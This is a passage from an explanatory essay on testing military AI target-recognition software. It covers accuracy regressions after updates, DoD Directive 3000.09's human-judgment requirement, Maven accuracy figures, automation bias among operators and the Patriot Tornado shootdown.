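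Average accuracy can hide such a loss. Suppose the old version of a recognizer is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test images. The new version corrects 60 of those errors and makes 30 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. If all 30 new errors are civilian buses labelled as military lorries, the update may have made the weapon more dangerous. Testers have to compare the two versions image by image and report the results for each type of object. The TNO camouflage tests and the radar rejection tests both found improvements in some results and losses in others.

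Retraining also changes the scale of a network's internal scores, so a rejection threshold chosen for the old version may accept far more unknown objects in the new one. Developers have to choose a new threshold, and testers have to repeat the withheld-class tests. The same applies when engineers compress a network to fit a drone's chip. Under the manual, testers should consider the effects of compression.

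Retesting slows updates. In Ukraine, the paint scheme that prompted an update could change before a month of tests was finished. Automated tests on stored images, using shared tools such as JATIC's, take much less time than a field trial, but they can only check for losses in performance on vehicles and conditions those images cover.

### The person who confirms

The text of Directive 3000.09 doesn't support the department's position, as described in a statement quoted by NOTUS, that the directive has always kept a human operator in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objects that neither version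 explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

In many systems, a person confirms each target. That person can catch some errors in clear video but few in radar images, and none if the software never displays the vehicle.

The directive covers software that cues targets to an operator only when it is part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June 2026 order, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for a tool like Maven, whose labels reach people who may be far from the weapon and the target.

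In the figures for Maven, analysts were correct 84% of the time and the software about 60%. As far as the reports show, those analysts worked without the software, so the figures don't measure how well analysts catch its errors after seeing its label. A human check might remove fewer errors than the figures suggest, because people tend to go along with a machine's answer, a habit known as automation bias.

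Suppose the software mislabels 100 objects, and an analyst looking at the images alone would get 16% wrong. If the analyst checks every object independently, at most about 16 wrong labels get through. If the analyst accepts half the labels without checking, those 50 get through along with up to 8 of the others, for a total of up to 58. Even the estimate of 16 may be too low, since a distant or partly hidden vehicle that misleads the software is also harder for a person to identify.

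A high score makes the second case more likely. In the Air Force test that Major General Simpson described, an operator who trusted the 90% figure would have had little reason to look again.

Patriot is the best-documented military case. The Army relied on operators to catch the system's known misclassifications, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to do so. Operators in that position can refuse to fire, but they have almost no independent information to base that decision on. The shootdown was a single accident with several causes, so it can't show how often operators accept a wrong label.

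Testers could measure that directly by giving trained crews a realistic stream of reports that includes some wrong labels with high scores, and giving another group the same images without labels. The difference between the groups would show how much the software sways people's judgments. Testers would also need to count the correct reports that crews reject, since a crew could catch every error by rejecting everything. The manual provides a basis for such a trial because it calls for evaluating whether users recognize unexpected behaviour, but it sets no pass mark for the crew either.
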